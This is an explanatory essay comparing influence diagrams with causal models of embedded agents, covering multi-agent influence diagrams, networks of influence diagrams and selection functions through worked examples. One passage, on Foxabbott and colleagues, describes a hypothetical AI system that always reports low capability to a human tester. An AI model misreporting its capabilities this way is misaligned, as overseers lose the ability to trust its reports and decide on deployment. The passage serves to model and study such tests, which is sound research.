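# How influence diagrams represent agents: decision and utility nodes compared with causal models of embedded agents

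## Background: causal graphs, influence diagrams and embedded agents

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Some nodes stand for things the decision maker does not choose, such as the weather. Others stand for choices, and at least one gives a numerical value for how good the outcome is. Decision analysts have used these diagrams since the 1970s to help people make good choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems trained towards an objective. In both uses, labels on the nodes represent the agent. A node labelled "decision" follows whichever rule gives the highest expected total across the nodes labelled "utility".

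A causal model of the same agent can omit the decision and utility labels. The agent is then part of the world like anything else, with causes and effects, and the ordinary arrows and equations must represent whatever makes it an agent. The two kinds of model can make the same predictions about everything a person does on a normal morning but different predictions about what she would do if her situation changed.

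### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X can directly change Y, and X is then called a parent of Y. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose account of causation most of this literature follows. In that example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm leads the security company to call.

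The graph alone leaves open how strongly the alarm depends on the burglar. A structural causal model supplies that. It has one equation for each variable X, of the form

X = f(parents of X, noise in X),

where the noise term stands for everything the modeller has left out. All the randomness sits in the noise terms, which Everitt and colleagues take to be independent of one another. Give each of them a value, work through the equations from the top of the graph down, and every variable has its value too.

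An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose an engineer presses the test button, which amounts to do(Alarm = on). The company calls, because its equation still contains the alarm, but a burglary is no more likely than before. An owner who merely hears the alarm, however, should think a burglary more likely. A soft intervention replaces the equation with another equation instead of a constant, as when the engineer makes the alarm less sensitive.

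A Bayesian network looks much the same, a loop-free graph with a probability table for each node, but its arrows need not be causal. They only have to represent the dependences between the variables correctly. For example, an arrow can run from rain to the weather forecast or from the forecast to rain, and with suitable tables both networks give the same probability for every combination of the two.

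### Decisions, utilities and policies

Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed the influence diagram at a time when decision analysts worked with decision trees. A tree has a separate branch for every sequence of choices and outcomes, so each additional yes-or-no variable can double its size. The first application dates from 1973, according to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*: a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf, whose purpose was to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. The region had too many possible scenarios for a tree. At first the analysts only wanted smaller trees and fewer probabilities to assess, and they then found that the diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policy makers. (Howard and Matheson's own *Influence Diagram Retrospective* puts the invention a little later, in the mid-1970s.)

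Influence diagrams did not at first spread far outside decision analysis. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributes their mild effect on automated reasoning to the lack of a formal basis for tasks such as reading independences off the graph and computing with it efficiently. Bayesian networks had this basis from the start and became the focus of research.

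An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node, like a variable in a Bayesian network or a causal model, has parents and a table or equation that gives its value in terms of them. A utility node assigns a real number to each combination of its parents' values, and if there are several utility nodes, the agent cares about their sum. A decision node has parents but no table or equation. The arrows into it, called information links, show what the agent knows when it chooses.

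A decision rule fills the gap. It maps whatever the agent knows at one decision to an action, or to a probability for each action if the agent randomises. A policy is all of an agent's decision rules together, so with a single decision the two are the same thing. Write π for a policy. With π in place every node has a table, the diagram yields a probability for every possible outcome, and the expected utility of the policy is

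V(π) = E[sum of the utility nodes, given π].

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher V. Unless policies tie, the numbers in the diagram determine the optimal policy, but they don't include it, so someone has to solve for it. Everitt and colleagues describe decisions as exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the model.

### An umbrella, with and without a forecast

Someone leaving home has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3. She has heard a forecast, which is right with probability 0.8 whether the day turns out wet or dry. Carrying the umbrella is worth 70 to her in rain and 80 in dry weather, when it is a nuisance. Leaving it behind is worth 0 in rain and 100 in dry weather.

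The diagram has four nodes. Rain and Forecast are chance nodes, with an arrow from Rain to Forecast. Umbrella is the decision node. Utility has two parents, Rain and Umbrella, because she does not care about the forecast for its own sake. The arrow from Forecast to Umbrella is an information link.

If we first remove the link, she must choose without a forecast. Carrying the umbrella is worth 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = 77. Leaving it is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so she should carry it.

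Now put the link back. Four combinations of weather and forecast are possible: rain with a forecast of rain (probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), rain with a forecast of dry weather (0.06), a dry day with a forecast of rain (0.14) and a dry day with a forecast of dry weather (0.56). A forecast of rain therefore raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, about 0.63. A forecast of dry weather lowers it to 0.06/0.62, just under 0.10. Carrying is the better choice whenever the probability of rain is above 2/9, or about 0.22, so she should carry the umbrella after the first forecast and leave it after the second. The expected utility of that policy is

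0.24 × 70 + 0.14 × 80 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.56 × 100 = 84.

She has only four policies that do not involve tossing a coin:

| After a forecast of rain | After a forecast of dry weather | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| carry | leave | 84 |
| carry | carry | 77 |
| leave | leave | 70 |
| leave | carry | 63 |

Randomising among them only averages their values, so 84 is the most she can expect. The information link is worth 84 − 77 = 7. Knowing the weather itself would be worth more, because she would carry the umbrella on exactly the wet days and expect 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91.

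An information link can also be worth nothing. If the forecast is right between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, the probability of rain stays at or above 2/9 after either forecast, so the best policy is always to carry the umbrella. Everitt and colleagues call an observation material if removing its link lowers the highest expected utility the agent can reach. The forecast is material at 80 per cent accuracy but not at 55 per cent, although the graph is the same in both cases.

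Comparing the diagram with and without the link required no other changes, because Umbrella has no equation of its own. In a structural causal model, adding an arrow into a variable requires a new equation for that variable, so the modeller would have to specify how the agent responds to the forecast. In the influence diagram, maximising expected utility determines that response.

### When the arrows are causal

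The calculation above does not require the arrows to be causal. Reversing the arrow between Rain and Forecast, and adjusting the tables to match, leaves the value of the best policy at 84. But the two diagrams make different predictions about what happens if someone tampers with the forecast. Under do(Forecast = rain), the original diagram correctly leaves the probability of rain at 0.3, while the reversed one raises it to 0.63.

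For most of their early history, influence diagrams had no causal interpretation. According to Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994, online 2013), decision analysts were concerned with the effects of decisions but avoided the word "cause", largely because it had no precise definition. The paper proposed a definition and introduced the term "causal influence diagram". Their *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) developed the idea and showed that an ordinary influence diagram can mislead readers about causes in two ways.

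A diagram can lack an arrow between two variables even when one causes the other. For example, someone bets on heads or tails in a fair coin toss, and the diagram has nodes for the bet and for winning but not for the coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side they choose, so the two nodes are independent and the diagram needs no arrow between them. But on any given toss, switching the bet would change whether they win.

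A diagram can also have an arrow where there is no direct cause. Suppose a doctor recommends a drug or advises against it, and this advice affects the patient's recovery only by affecting whether the patient takes the drug. Suppose also that some gene influences both how patients react to advice and how they react to the drug. Patients who took the drug against advice will then differ genetically, on average, from those who took it on advice. If the diagram omits the gene, it needs an arrow from the advice to recovery, because the advice still carries information about recovery even among patients who took the drug.

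Heckerman and Shachter's remedy is to ask what would stay the same if the decision maker chose differently. They call a variable unresponsive to a decision if it takes the same value whatever she chooses, in every state of the world she thinks possible. The coin is unresponsive to the bet, but winning is responsive to it, even though winning and the bet are statistically independent. In their definition of a causal influence diagram, every variable is unresponsive to the decisions once its parents' values are held fixed. Causal claims are therefore always relative to the available decisions and to the beliefs of the person who makes them.

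Heckerman and Shachter also define a stricter version, canonical form, which moves all the uncertainty into nodes that the decisions cannot affect and makes everything downstream of a decision a deterministic function of its parents. In the drug example, this requires an extra chance node for the patient's type: one who follows advice, does the opposite, always takes the drug or never takes it. The type and the recommendation together determine whether the patient takes the drug. The extra node corresponds to the noise term in Pearl's equations, and they show that each representation can encode the other, with hidden common causes added where necessary.

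Their condition constrains only what lies downstream of a decision. The umbrella diagram with its first arrow reversed satisfies it, since taking an umbrella affects neither the weather nor the forecast. The reversed diagram is adequate for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but not for predicting what would happen if someone hacked the weather service. Everitt and colleagues therefore define "causal influence diagram" more strictly, requiring every arrow to be causal, including arrows into a decision, since what the agent observes can change what it does. Comparing influence diagrams with causal models requires this stricter definition.

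### What is lost when the rule is written in

With every arrow causal, the step from an influence diagram to a structural causal model is short. Solve for the best decision rule and write it in as the missing equation:

Umbrella = carry if Forecast is rain, otherwise leave.

Everitt and colleagues use a hybrid model that has equations for everything except the decision. Choosing a policy turns it into an ordinary structural causal model, in which every intervention has its usual meaning. For example, under do(Forecast = rain), the agent carries the umbrella even on the 70 per cent of days that stay dry, when she doesn't need it.

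The finished model does not represent the maximisation. Its equations would be the same if she had never compared outcomes and did what her grandmother taught her, or if a device handed her an umbrella after every forecast of rain. Utility is now a variable that depends on two others and affects nothing. The equation for Umbrella does not reveal her preferences either, because the same rule would be optimal for someone who gets no benefit from staying dry but likes to act on forecasts.

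The two models can give different predictions when something changes. Suppose the forecasts become no better than coin tosses. In the finished causal model, this is a soft intervention on Forecast, which changes the equation for Forecast but not the one for Umbrella. She keeps obeying the forecast, and her expected utility falls to 73.5. In the influence diagram, we change the same number and solve again. The best rule is now to carry the umbrella every day, which gives an expected utility of 77. Which prediction is right depends on whether she finds out about the change in the forecasts and adjusts her rule. The grandmother's pupil gets 73.5, as does the person who chose her rule carefully last year and hasn't reviewed it since.

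When a decision label is used to predict behaviour, it is an empirical claim that whatever fills the node responds optimally to the rest of the diagram, and would still do so if the diagram changed. Everitt and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physical make-up (the physical stance) and predicting it by treating it as having beliefs and goals (the intentional stance). A causal graph can represent the physical stance and an influence diagram the intentional stance. This contrast is fair but incomplete, because a causal model could also include the process that produced the decision rule, for example by adding mechanism nodes, which stand for how each variable depends on its parents.

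### Embedded agents and the argument over labels

An embedded agent is physically part of the environment it acts on and models. Each of its choices is an event in that environment with its own causes, and other things there can influence, copy or predict the choice.

In Heckerman and Shachter's older framework, a decision variable cannot be caused, because it is under the decision maker's control. This convention is sensible for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, since she does not need to predict her own choice before making it. It is much less suitable when the modeller is a third party who has to predict what the decision maker will do.

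Two decision theorists argued online about the terminology of influence diagrams. One thought the name "influence diagram" silly, since a Bayesian network for a decision problem is still a Bayesian network. The other defended the labels because they show which variable the agent sets. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty according to what it expects a player to choose. The graph has one node for the player's action and another for the prediction, and one can formally intervene on either. In a plain causal graph, readers have to infer from the variable names that the action is the one to choose, while an influence diagram shows this by the shape of the node. The defender thought this a fairly small benefit, and expected a larger one where many decisions depend on different pieces of local knowledge, as with a company's policies.

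The two largely agreed on the mathematics. Heckerman and Shachter define a Bayesian network as an influence diagram that has only chance nodes, which makes the influence diagram the more general object. The critic instead described an influence diagram as a Bayesian network whose decision nodes must have tables that satisfy some condition of optimality. Both descriptions are correct, but in the second the modeller imposes the optimality condition from outside the network, and this was the critic's real objection. The critic argued that special nodes for actions and utilities encourage people to think of agents as separate from the world, and that labelling a node "decision" does not explain what makes it one. The critic wanted a kind of model in which one could recognise an agent by its structure, but offered only a deliberately bad example, which was to allow loops in the graph and count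 the arrows that run backwards as agency.

The defender replied that some processes imagine alternatives and select among them, while others, such as a thermostat, merely react. A decision label marks where one expects a process of the first kind. The defender also granted that an imaginative process can consist entirely of unimaginative parts, as a mind consists of neurons, so the difference must lie in how the parts are arranged. This concedes a good deal to the critic, because a causal model with enough detail ought to contain that arrangement. The label would then be shorthand for something one could in principle find without it.

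Neither of them said what that arrangement is, or how much of it a model must include before the label becomes redundant. A graph of her actions and their results is not enough, because in the umbrella example the careful chooser and the grandmother's pupil have the same graph. What would we have to add to that graph, or do to the system it describes, to tell them apart without a label?

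## Two players who hold different models of each other

A player in a game has to predict the other player, so whether the opponent weighs up outcomes or follows a habit matters to the player's choice, and a model of the game has to represent it. The simplest way to extend an influence diagram to several agents is to assume that everyone maximises utility and that everyone knows this. Later versions let each player have a model of the other that can be wrong.

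### One diagram for several agents

Koller and Milch (2001; journal version 2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, divided the decision and utility nodes of an influence diagram among several agents. In their example, Alice may build a patio, which she would value more with an ocean view. A tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view, and she considers poisoning the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor to reduce the chance that it dies over the winter. Alice has to decide about the patio before winter, knowing whether a doctor has come but unable to see how healthy the tree is.

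Alice has two decision nodes, PoisonTree and BuildPatio, and Bob has one, TreeDoctor. TreeSick and TreeDead are chance nodes. Each agent has its own utility nodes and maximises the expected sum of those alone.

The value of Alice's policy now depends on Bob's, so neither of them has a best policy in isolation. Write V_A(π_A, π_B) for Alice's expected utility when she follows π_A and he follows π_B. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can gain by changing policy alone, which for Alice means

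V_A(π_A, π_B) ≥ V_A(π′_A, π_B) for every other policy π′_A,

and likewise for Bob. If we fix Bob's decision rule, his node becomes a chance node and the rest is an ordinary influence diagram for Alice. If we fix everyone's rules, we get a Bayesian network. A diagram can have several equilibria, and then it does not determine which of them the players will reach.

### Which rules an agent needs to know

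To decide whether to poison the tree, Alice needs to know when Bob would call a tree doctor. Koller and Milch therefore say that her decision, PoisonTree, strategically relies on his, TreeDoctor. In general, a decision D relies on another decision D′ if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule for D suboptimal. Bob's decision does not rely on Alice's, because he sees whether the tree is sick, and given that, its chance of survival is the same whether or not she poisoned it.

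Koller and Milch's graphical test for this is called s-reachability. The test adds an extra parent to D′ to represent the decision rule used there. D′ is s-reachable from D if learning the value of this parent could still give information about the utilities that D can affect, once the choice at D and everything the agent observes there are known. This can be checked from the diagram's arrows alone. An extra parent of TreeDoctor can influence Alice's utility through the doctor's visit and the death of the tree, and nothing she observes before poisoning the tree blocks that path. The only path from an extra parent of PoisonTree to Bob's utility runs through TreeSick, which Bob observes, so that path is blocked.

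A player who sees an action may still need to know the rule behind it. When Alice decides about the patio, she knows whether a doctor came, but she learns little about the tree from a visit if Bob calls the doctor at the first yellow leaf. BuildPatio therefore relies on TreeDoctor too, so we solve TreeDoctor first, then BuildPatio, then PoisonTree. If two decisions rely on each other, as when both players move at once and each cares what the other does, we have to solve them together.

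If the test finds no open path, the rule at D′ is irrelevant for all probabilities and utilities. If it finds one, the rule is relevant for some probabilities and utilities but may be irrelevant for those in a particular diagram, just as a forecast can be too inaccurate to be useful. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) uses the same test to determine which arrows run between mechanism nodes.

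Breaking a game up in this way can save a great deal of computation. Koller and Milch tested it on a game in which landowners along a road decide in turn what to build, each affected only by the nearest plots. With four plots, the standard table of strategies has about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries, but their method solved the game with 34 plots in under an hour and a half.

All of this assumes that the players share the diagram. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) that all agents in a multi-agent influence diagram have the same correct beliefs about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on. An equilibrium also requires each agent to expect the others to maximise their utility. The diagram therefore can't represent an Alice who wrongly thinks that Bob would never pay for a doctor.

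### Solving one agent's diagram inside another's

Milch and Koller (2000, online 2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, had already described how an observer can use someone else's influence diagram. In their fictional example, Iraq may buy anthrax and develop a missile to attack American air force personnel. The United States has a vaccine but, for ethical reasons, has not tested it in controlled studies. Iraq may have tested it. American analysts put the probability that the vaccine works at 0.8. They cannot observe whether Iraq has bought anthrax, but their satellites would detect a fire at the old, fire-prone plant where Iraq would have to develop the missile.

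The analysts draw Iraq's decision problem as an influence diagram and solve it by working backwards from the last decision. Then they delete the utility nodes and turn each decision node into a chance node that follows the optimal rule with probability 1. The result is a Bayesian network, which lets them reason from effects to causes. With the numbers in the example, buying anthrax makes sense for Iraq only if it has found the vaccine ineffective. A fire is strong evidence that Iraq is working on the missile, which suggests that it has bought anthrax and therefore that the vaccine does not work. The analysts' confidence in the vaccine then drops below 0.8.

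This is the same step as writing the best rule into the umbrella diagram, and it has the same limit. If anthrax became more expensive, the analysts would have to go back and solve the influence diagram again.

Milch and Koller describe three limits of their method. All agents start from a common prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before anyone observes anything, so they can disagree only because they have seen different things. The decision maker's utilities are common knowledge, although the modeller can relax this by adding a chance node for a preference that only the decision maker observes, such as Iraq's distaste for dealing with criminals. Only one agent makes decisions. If Alice and Bob both decide, Bob cannot solve Alice's diagram first, because her best rule may depend on his.

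### Networks of influence diagrams

In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer (2008, online 2014) represent two decision makers using a larger graph whose nodes, called blocks, are multi-agent influence diagrams. Each block represents one way of looking at the game, and the top-level block in their main example represents reality. Links between blocks show which model an agent uses, or which model another agent believes it uses.

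In that example, Alice and Bob manage baseball teams. Alice can order a runner to steal a base during the next pitch. Bob can order a pitch-out, which makes it more likely that a stealing runner is out but costs his team something if the runner stays put. They decide at the same moment, and both know who is leading. When Alice leads and orders a steal against a pitch-out, the runner is out with probability 0.8, which is worth −60 to her, and safe with probability 0.2, which is worth 110. Her expected utility is 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 110 = −26. The other cases work the same way, and Bob's utility is always the negative of hers:

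| Alice's expected utility when she leads | Bob pitches out | Bob pitches normally |
|---|---|---|
| Alice orders a steal | −26 | −4 |
| Alice keeps the runner on base | 10 | 0 |

Keeping the runner on base is better for her whatever Bob does. He therefore pitches normally, and both expect 0. The same policies are the equilibrium when Bob leads. (Gal and Pfeffer report that Alice should steal a fifth of the time when she leads, which doesn't fit the payoffs they print. The figures here follow from those payoffs.)

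Now suppose experts publicly advise Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out. Managers feel pressure to follow the advice because they can then blame the experts if things go wrong. Bob thinks Alice will follow the advice with probability 0.7 and otherwise choose the best response to what she expects of him. Alice thinks the same about Bob.

The network has two more blocks. In block S, Steal is a chance node that is always "true", and in block P, PitchOut is a chance node that is always "true". The top-level block also contains chance nodes called Mod nodes, whose values are blocks. Mod[Bob, Steal] represents Bob's beliefs about which block Alice uses to decide whether to steal. Its value is S with probability 0.7 and the top-level block with probability 0.3. Mod[Alice, PitchOut] works the same way with block P. Both managers are certain that they themselves use the top-level block.

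When Alice leads, a pitch-out gives Bob 26 if she steals and −10 if she doesn't, so he expects 0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × (−10) = 15.2. A normal pitch gives him 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. He therefore pitches out, and would do so for any probability of a steal above 0.3125. But Alice still does best by keeping her runner on base, so Bob wastes a pitch and loses 10. With an accurate model of Alice, he would have lost nothing.

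### What an agent should do and what it does

To define an equilibrium, Gal and Pfeffer convert the network into one large multi-agent influence diagram. Each decision in each block gets a decision node for the best response and, for every agent, a chance node for what that agent expects to happen at that decision. A Mod node determines which block's action an agent's expectation copies. If Mod[Bob, Steal] is S, Bob's expectation copies the action in block S. If its value is the top-level block, his expectation copies Alice's action there. Each agent also gets a separate copy of everything downstream of a decision, because agents who expect different actions also expect different consequences.

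A Nash equilibrium of the large diagram then gives two answers for each decision in each block. The best response strategy is the rule at the decision node, and it represents what the agent should do given its beliefs. The actually played strategy is what the agent does once its own Mod node has determined which block it uses. In the simplest case, where the agent observes nothing and its Mod node has no parents, the probability of action a in block K is

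φ_K(a) = P(Mod = K) × θ_K(a) + the sum over other blocks L of P(Mod = L) × φ_L(a),

where θ is the best response strategy and φ the actually played one. In the baseball example both managers are certain to use the top-level block, so the two strategies are the same.

Alice's best response differs from what she actually does if we move the uncertainty from Bob's beliefs to Alice herself. Suppose her own Mod node gives probability 0.7 to block S, and Bob is certain that she uses the top-level block. Her best response is still never to steal, but she actually steals with probability 0.7. Bob has the same expectation as before and pitches out again, but this time the 15.2 he expects is correct.

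Mod nodes can also have parents, which lets an agent plan around its own future mistakes. Gal and Pfeffer describe a toothpaste company that decides first whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Advertising raises the probability of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7, but executives who have paid for an advertisement believe it is 0.9. With the published payoffs, this bias doesn't change their decision, because increasing production after advertising is the right choice even at 0.7. The effect Gal and Pfeffer describe appears if we raise the loss from advertising, increasing production and selling little from 70 to 120. Unbiased executives would then advertise and leave production alone, which is worth 23. Biased executives who advertised would increase production, which is worth 13 at the true probability. If they foresee this, they should not advertise, which is worth 15.

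### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, an accurate model of Alice can help Bob score more than he would with the equilibrium policy. If Alice plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, Bob averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round with paper, 0 with rock and −0.25 with scissors. The equilibrium policy, which plays each move a third of the time, averages 0 against any opponent.

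A diagram with a decision node for each player cannot represent Bob's belief that Alice has this habit, because she must respond optimally in it. An influence diagram for Bob alone, with Alice's move as a chance node, can represent that belief, but not his suspicion that she may be thinking about him too. A network can represent both if Bob assigns probability q to a block in which Alice follows her habit and 1 − q to the top-level block, in which she responds to him and knows what he suspects.

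| What Bob believes about Alice | Diagram that can express it | Bob's equilibrium play | What he expects per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| She maximises and understands the game as he does | a decision node for each player | each move a third of the time | 0 |
| She follows her habit | Bob's own diagram, with her move as a chance node | paper | 0.25 |
| Habit with probability 0.9, otherwise a best response | network | paper | 0.125 |
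| Habit with probability 0.5, otherwise a best response | network | each move a third of the time | 0 |

In the third row, a thinking Alice will play scissors against Bob's paper, so he expects 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.125. In the last row his advantage disappears, because a thinking Alice can play rock one time in six and split the rest equally between paper and scissors, which makes all three moves equally likely from Bob's point of view. She can cancel out the habit this way whenever q is at most two thirds. A moderately confident belief that an opponent has a weakness can therefore be worth nothing if the opponent may also be someone who knows about that belief.

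Gal and Pfeffer built a program on a network of this kind. It starts with a predictor that guesses Alice's next move from recent rounds. If Bob expects her to play the predicted move, say rock, he plays paper. If Alice expects paper, she plays scissors. If Bob expects scissors, he plays rock, and if Alice expects rock, she plays paper. These models of Alice cover all three moves, so more levels would add nothing. During play, the program estimates which level Alice is using and plays the best response.

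Gal and Pfeffer's program beat each of the ten best programs from the first automatic rock-paper-scissors competition, playing ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each. However, they had changed the opponents in two ways. The winner of the original competition normally switched to equilibrium play when it was losing, and Gal and Pfeffer turned this off because it would have hidden the reasoning they wanted to detect. They also let the opponents use only the last 100 rounds of history, although their own program used only the last four. The matches are good evidence that a program can learn how many steps ahead its opponent is thinking, but weaker evidence that this program would have won the original competition.

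### Disagreement without different evidence

Players can also disagree about the world itself. In another version of the baseball game, Bob is sure the runner is slow but thinks that, with probability 0.8, Alice believes the runner is fast. A fast runner is out 40 per cent of the time against a pitch-out and 20 per cent otherwise, so Alice would have the runner steal if she believed this. Given the same payoffs as before, Bob therefore pitches out. In fact, Alice also knows the runner is slow and keeps him on base.

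Gal and Pfeffer present this as a case without a common prior, but Foxabbott and colleagues describe the networks as assuming a common prior over the agents' types. The runner example supports Gal and Pfeffer. If both managers started from the same probabilities and differed only in what they had observed, Alice could be certain that the runner is fast only if her observations had zero probability of occurring with a slow runner. Bob could not then be sure that the runner is slow and also think it likely that Alice is certain the runner is fast.

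Foxabbott and colleagues go further and let agents disagree about the graph as well as the numbers, at every level of belief about belief. In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capability level honestly. She can see the true level and will deploy the system only if its report is honest. The system wrongly believes that she sees only its report and wants to deploy only weak systems. So it always reports low capability, and if it is highly capable, she does not deploy it. This pair of policies is not an equilibrium in her model or in the system's. Foxabbott and colleagues argue that equilibrium is often the wrong prediction when beliefs conflict like this. They propose instead a finite chain of best responses that starts from the deepest level of belief and works up. The rock-paper-scissors program works in much the same way.

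### What the conversions preserve

A network converts into a multi-agent influence diagram without loops as long as no agent models itself as using a second block, in which it models itself as using a third, and so on back to the first. Blocks may still refer to each other in a circle through different agents ("I think that you think that I think"). Bob's best response then depends on Alice's and hers on his, but the equilibrium condition represents this dependence, so the diagram needs no arrows for it. The size of the resulting diagram is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. Conversely, a multi-agent influence diagram is already a network with one block.

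Gal and Pfeffer also compare their networks with Bayesian games, which the economist John Harsanyi developed to represent private information. Each player in a Bayesian game has a "type" that covers everything the player knows, believes and wants. Gal and Pfeffer prove that every Bayesian game has an equivalent network whose size grows in proportion to the size of the game. The network has one block for each type, and the equilibrium strategies of the types match those of the blocks. Every network can also be converted into a Bayesian game, but their method, which goes through a game tree and then a table of all strategies, can increase the size exponentially at each step. They say more compact conversions may be possible. Their claim that networks can be exponentially smaller applies to Bayesian games written out in full, with a joint distribution over everyone else's types for each type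 of each player.

Equivalence here means that the agents choose the same strategies, but a reader can no longer recover the agents' models of each other from the converted diagram. The diagram has one chance node for what Bob expects Alice to do and another for who is leading, but it doesn't mark the first as a belief and the second as a fact. A Bayesian game is similarly ambiguous when two types have different utility functions, because the types could differ in what they want or in what they believe about some chance event.

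The networks also keep the original labels. Each decision in each block is either a decision node, which maximises a stated utility, or a chance node with a fixed table, and irrational behaviour is always represented as some mixture of these. As in the umbrella example, the choice of label matters once circumstances change. If Alice swaps her slow runner for a fast one and everyone knows it, stealing when she leads becomes worth 42 against a pitch-out and 72 against a normal pitch. If Alice responds to payoffs, she starts to steal, whereas if she obeys the experts, she was already stealing and would continue even if the runner were injured. The network predicts both correctly, but only because the modeller drew a decision node in one block and a chance node in the other. John Wentworth's comment on the paper contrasts this with causal models in which the agent's model of the world is part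 of the graph.

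## An investor whose choice depends on a model of the payout

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a causal graph without decision or utility nodes, in which an agent's model of the world is one of the causes of its action. In his example, an investor can put any amount from $0 to $1 into a venture, and the payout depends on how much she invests. He compared her with an ordinary variable that happens to have the same value as her investment, and asked how the two would differ in behavior.

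### A function that takes a model as its input

Wentworth started from the formula *(A → B) → A*, the title of a short post by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. A is the set of available actions and B is the set of outcomes. An arrow between two sets stands for a function, so A → B is a function that assigns an outcome to every action, which makes it a model of what each action leads to. The whole formula describes a function that takes such a model as input and returns an action. It is a type in the programmer's sense, which means it specifies the function's input and output but not how the function gets from one to the other.

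Garrabrant also read the arrows causally. On that reading, an action happens because it would lead to a certain outcome. For example, someone opens an umbrella because opening it would keep her dry. An ordinary causal graph can't show this directly, because its arrows start at variables and the arrow needed here would have to start at another arrow.

Wentworth's solution was to treat the model as a variable. Write M for the full list of equations in the graph. The investor reads M before she decides, so

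A = f(M, noise)

B = g(A, noise), where M specifies the function g.

In his drawings, a cloud surrounds the part of the graph that the agent reads, and an arrow runs from the cloud to A. No chain of arrows leads from the payout back to the investment, although the drawing looks like it has a loop because A is also inside the cloud and the payout comes after the investment. The investor responds to the equation for the payout, which is already in place when she invests, not to the payout itself.

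In one sense every variable depends on M, since M contains the equation for each variable. The payout depends on M only in this sense, as a falling stone depends on the law of gravity. The investment also depends on M in another way, because all of M is an input to f, so the investor can use M to work out the payout for an investment of 0, 0.25 or 1 before choosing one.

An observer can never infer the whole model from the action it leads to. With two actions and two outcomes, there are four possible models, one for each way of assigning outcomes to actions, so at least two must lead to the same action. Garrabrant therefore described such functions as "lossy". One reader found the word misleading because the point is only that different situations can call for the same action. For example, an investor who expects a bonus of 0.10 on top of every payout should invest the same amount as one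 who doesn't.

### Fixing the payout

Suppose an investor who puts in A receives √A and wants the largest net gain, √A − A. Her best choice is A = 0.25, which pays 0.50, a net gain of 0.25. A second investor always puts in 0.25, for example by standing order. In a causal graph, his investment is an ordinary node without parents. As long as the payout is √A, the two investors' accounts look the same.

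Then someone intervenes and fixes the payout at 0.50, whatever the investment. The first investor's model now contains the equation B = 0.50, so she invests nothing and gains 0.50. The second investor's standing order still pays in 0.25, so he gains 0.25. Since the size of the payout hasn't changed, the first investor is reacting to the fact that it no longer depends on her investment.

| Payout | She invests | Her net gain | He invests | His net gain |
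|---|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 × √A | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 × √A | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 for any investment | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

According to Wentworth, models with and without agents differ only in such predictions about interventions and counterfactuals. An influence diagram with a decision node for A and a utility node for B − A would give the same figures for the first investor if we solved it again for each row. So in her case, the cloud and the labels are two ways of drawing the same thing. Their predictions could differ only if f did something other than maximise.

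### Maximising is one way to use a model

Argmax has Garrabrant's type. It takes a function that assigns a number to each action, and it returns an action with the highest number. A decision node does this with expected utility, so it is a special case of a node that takes a model as input.

Many other functions have this type. One returns the action with the lowest number. Another goes through the actions in order and returns the first that is good enough. A third ignores its input and always returns the same action, so the standing order has this type too. The type is therefore too broad to define agency by itself. Wentworth's condition is stricter because it requires the action to change when the model does.

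The computer scientists Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva had been studying functions of this type since at least 2010, under the name "selection functions". *A Game-Theoretic Computational Interpretation of Proofs in Classical Analysis* (2012) describes a product that combines two selection functions into one for a pair of choices. It also notes that the same construction appears in backtracking algorithms, proof theory and backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move.

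*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) brought selection functions into economics to describe people who do not maximise anything obvious, and to keep the description of a person separate from the rules of the game. In this framework, changing one player's goal means replacing only that player's selection function.

One example from Hedges and colleagues is a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. His selection function takes the price list and returns a wine. They grant that one could redefine his preferences to rank the second most expensive wine best, but they say this would change the causal model of his behaviour, even though his choices would be the same. The selection function leaves open whether he chooses out of habit or for some further reason that the menu doesn't show.

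Another example is a beauty contest in which three judges choose between two contestants by majority vote. One judge doesn't care who wins and only wants to have voted for the winner. If the other two judges agree, his vote doesn't change the result, but he still wants to vote with them. If they disagree, his vote decides the contest, so he is happy either way.

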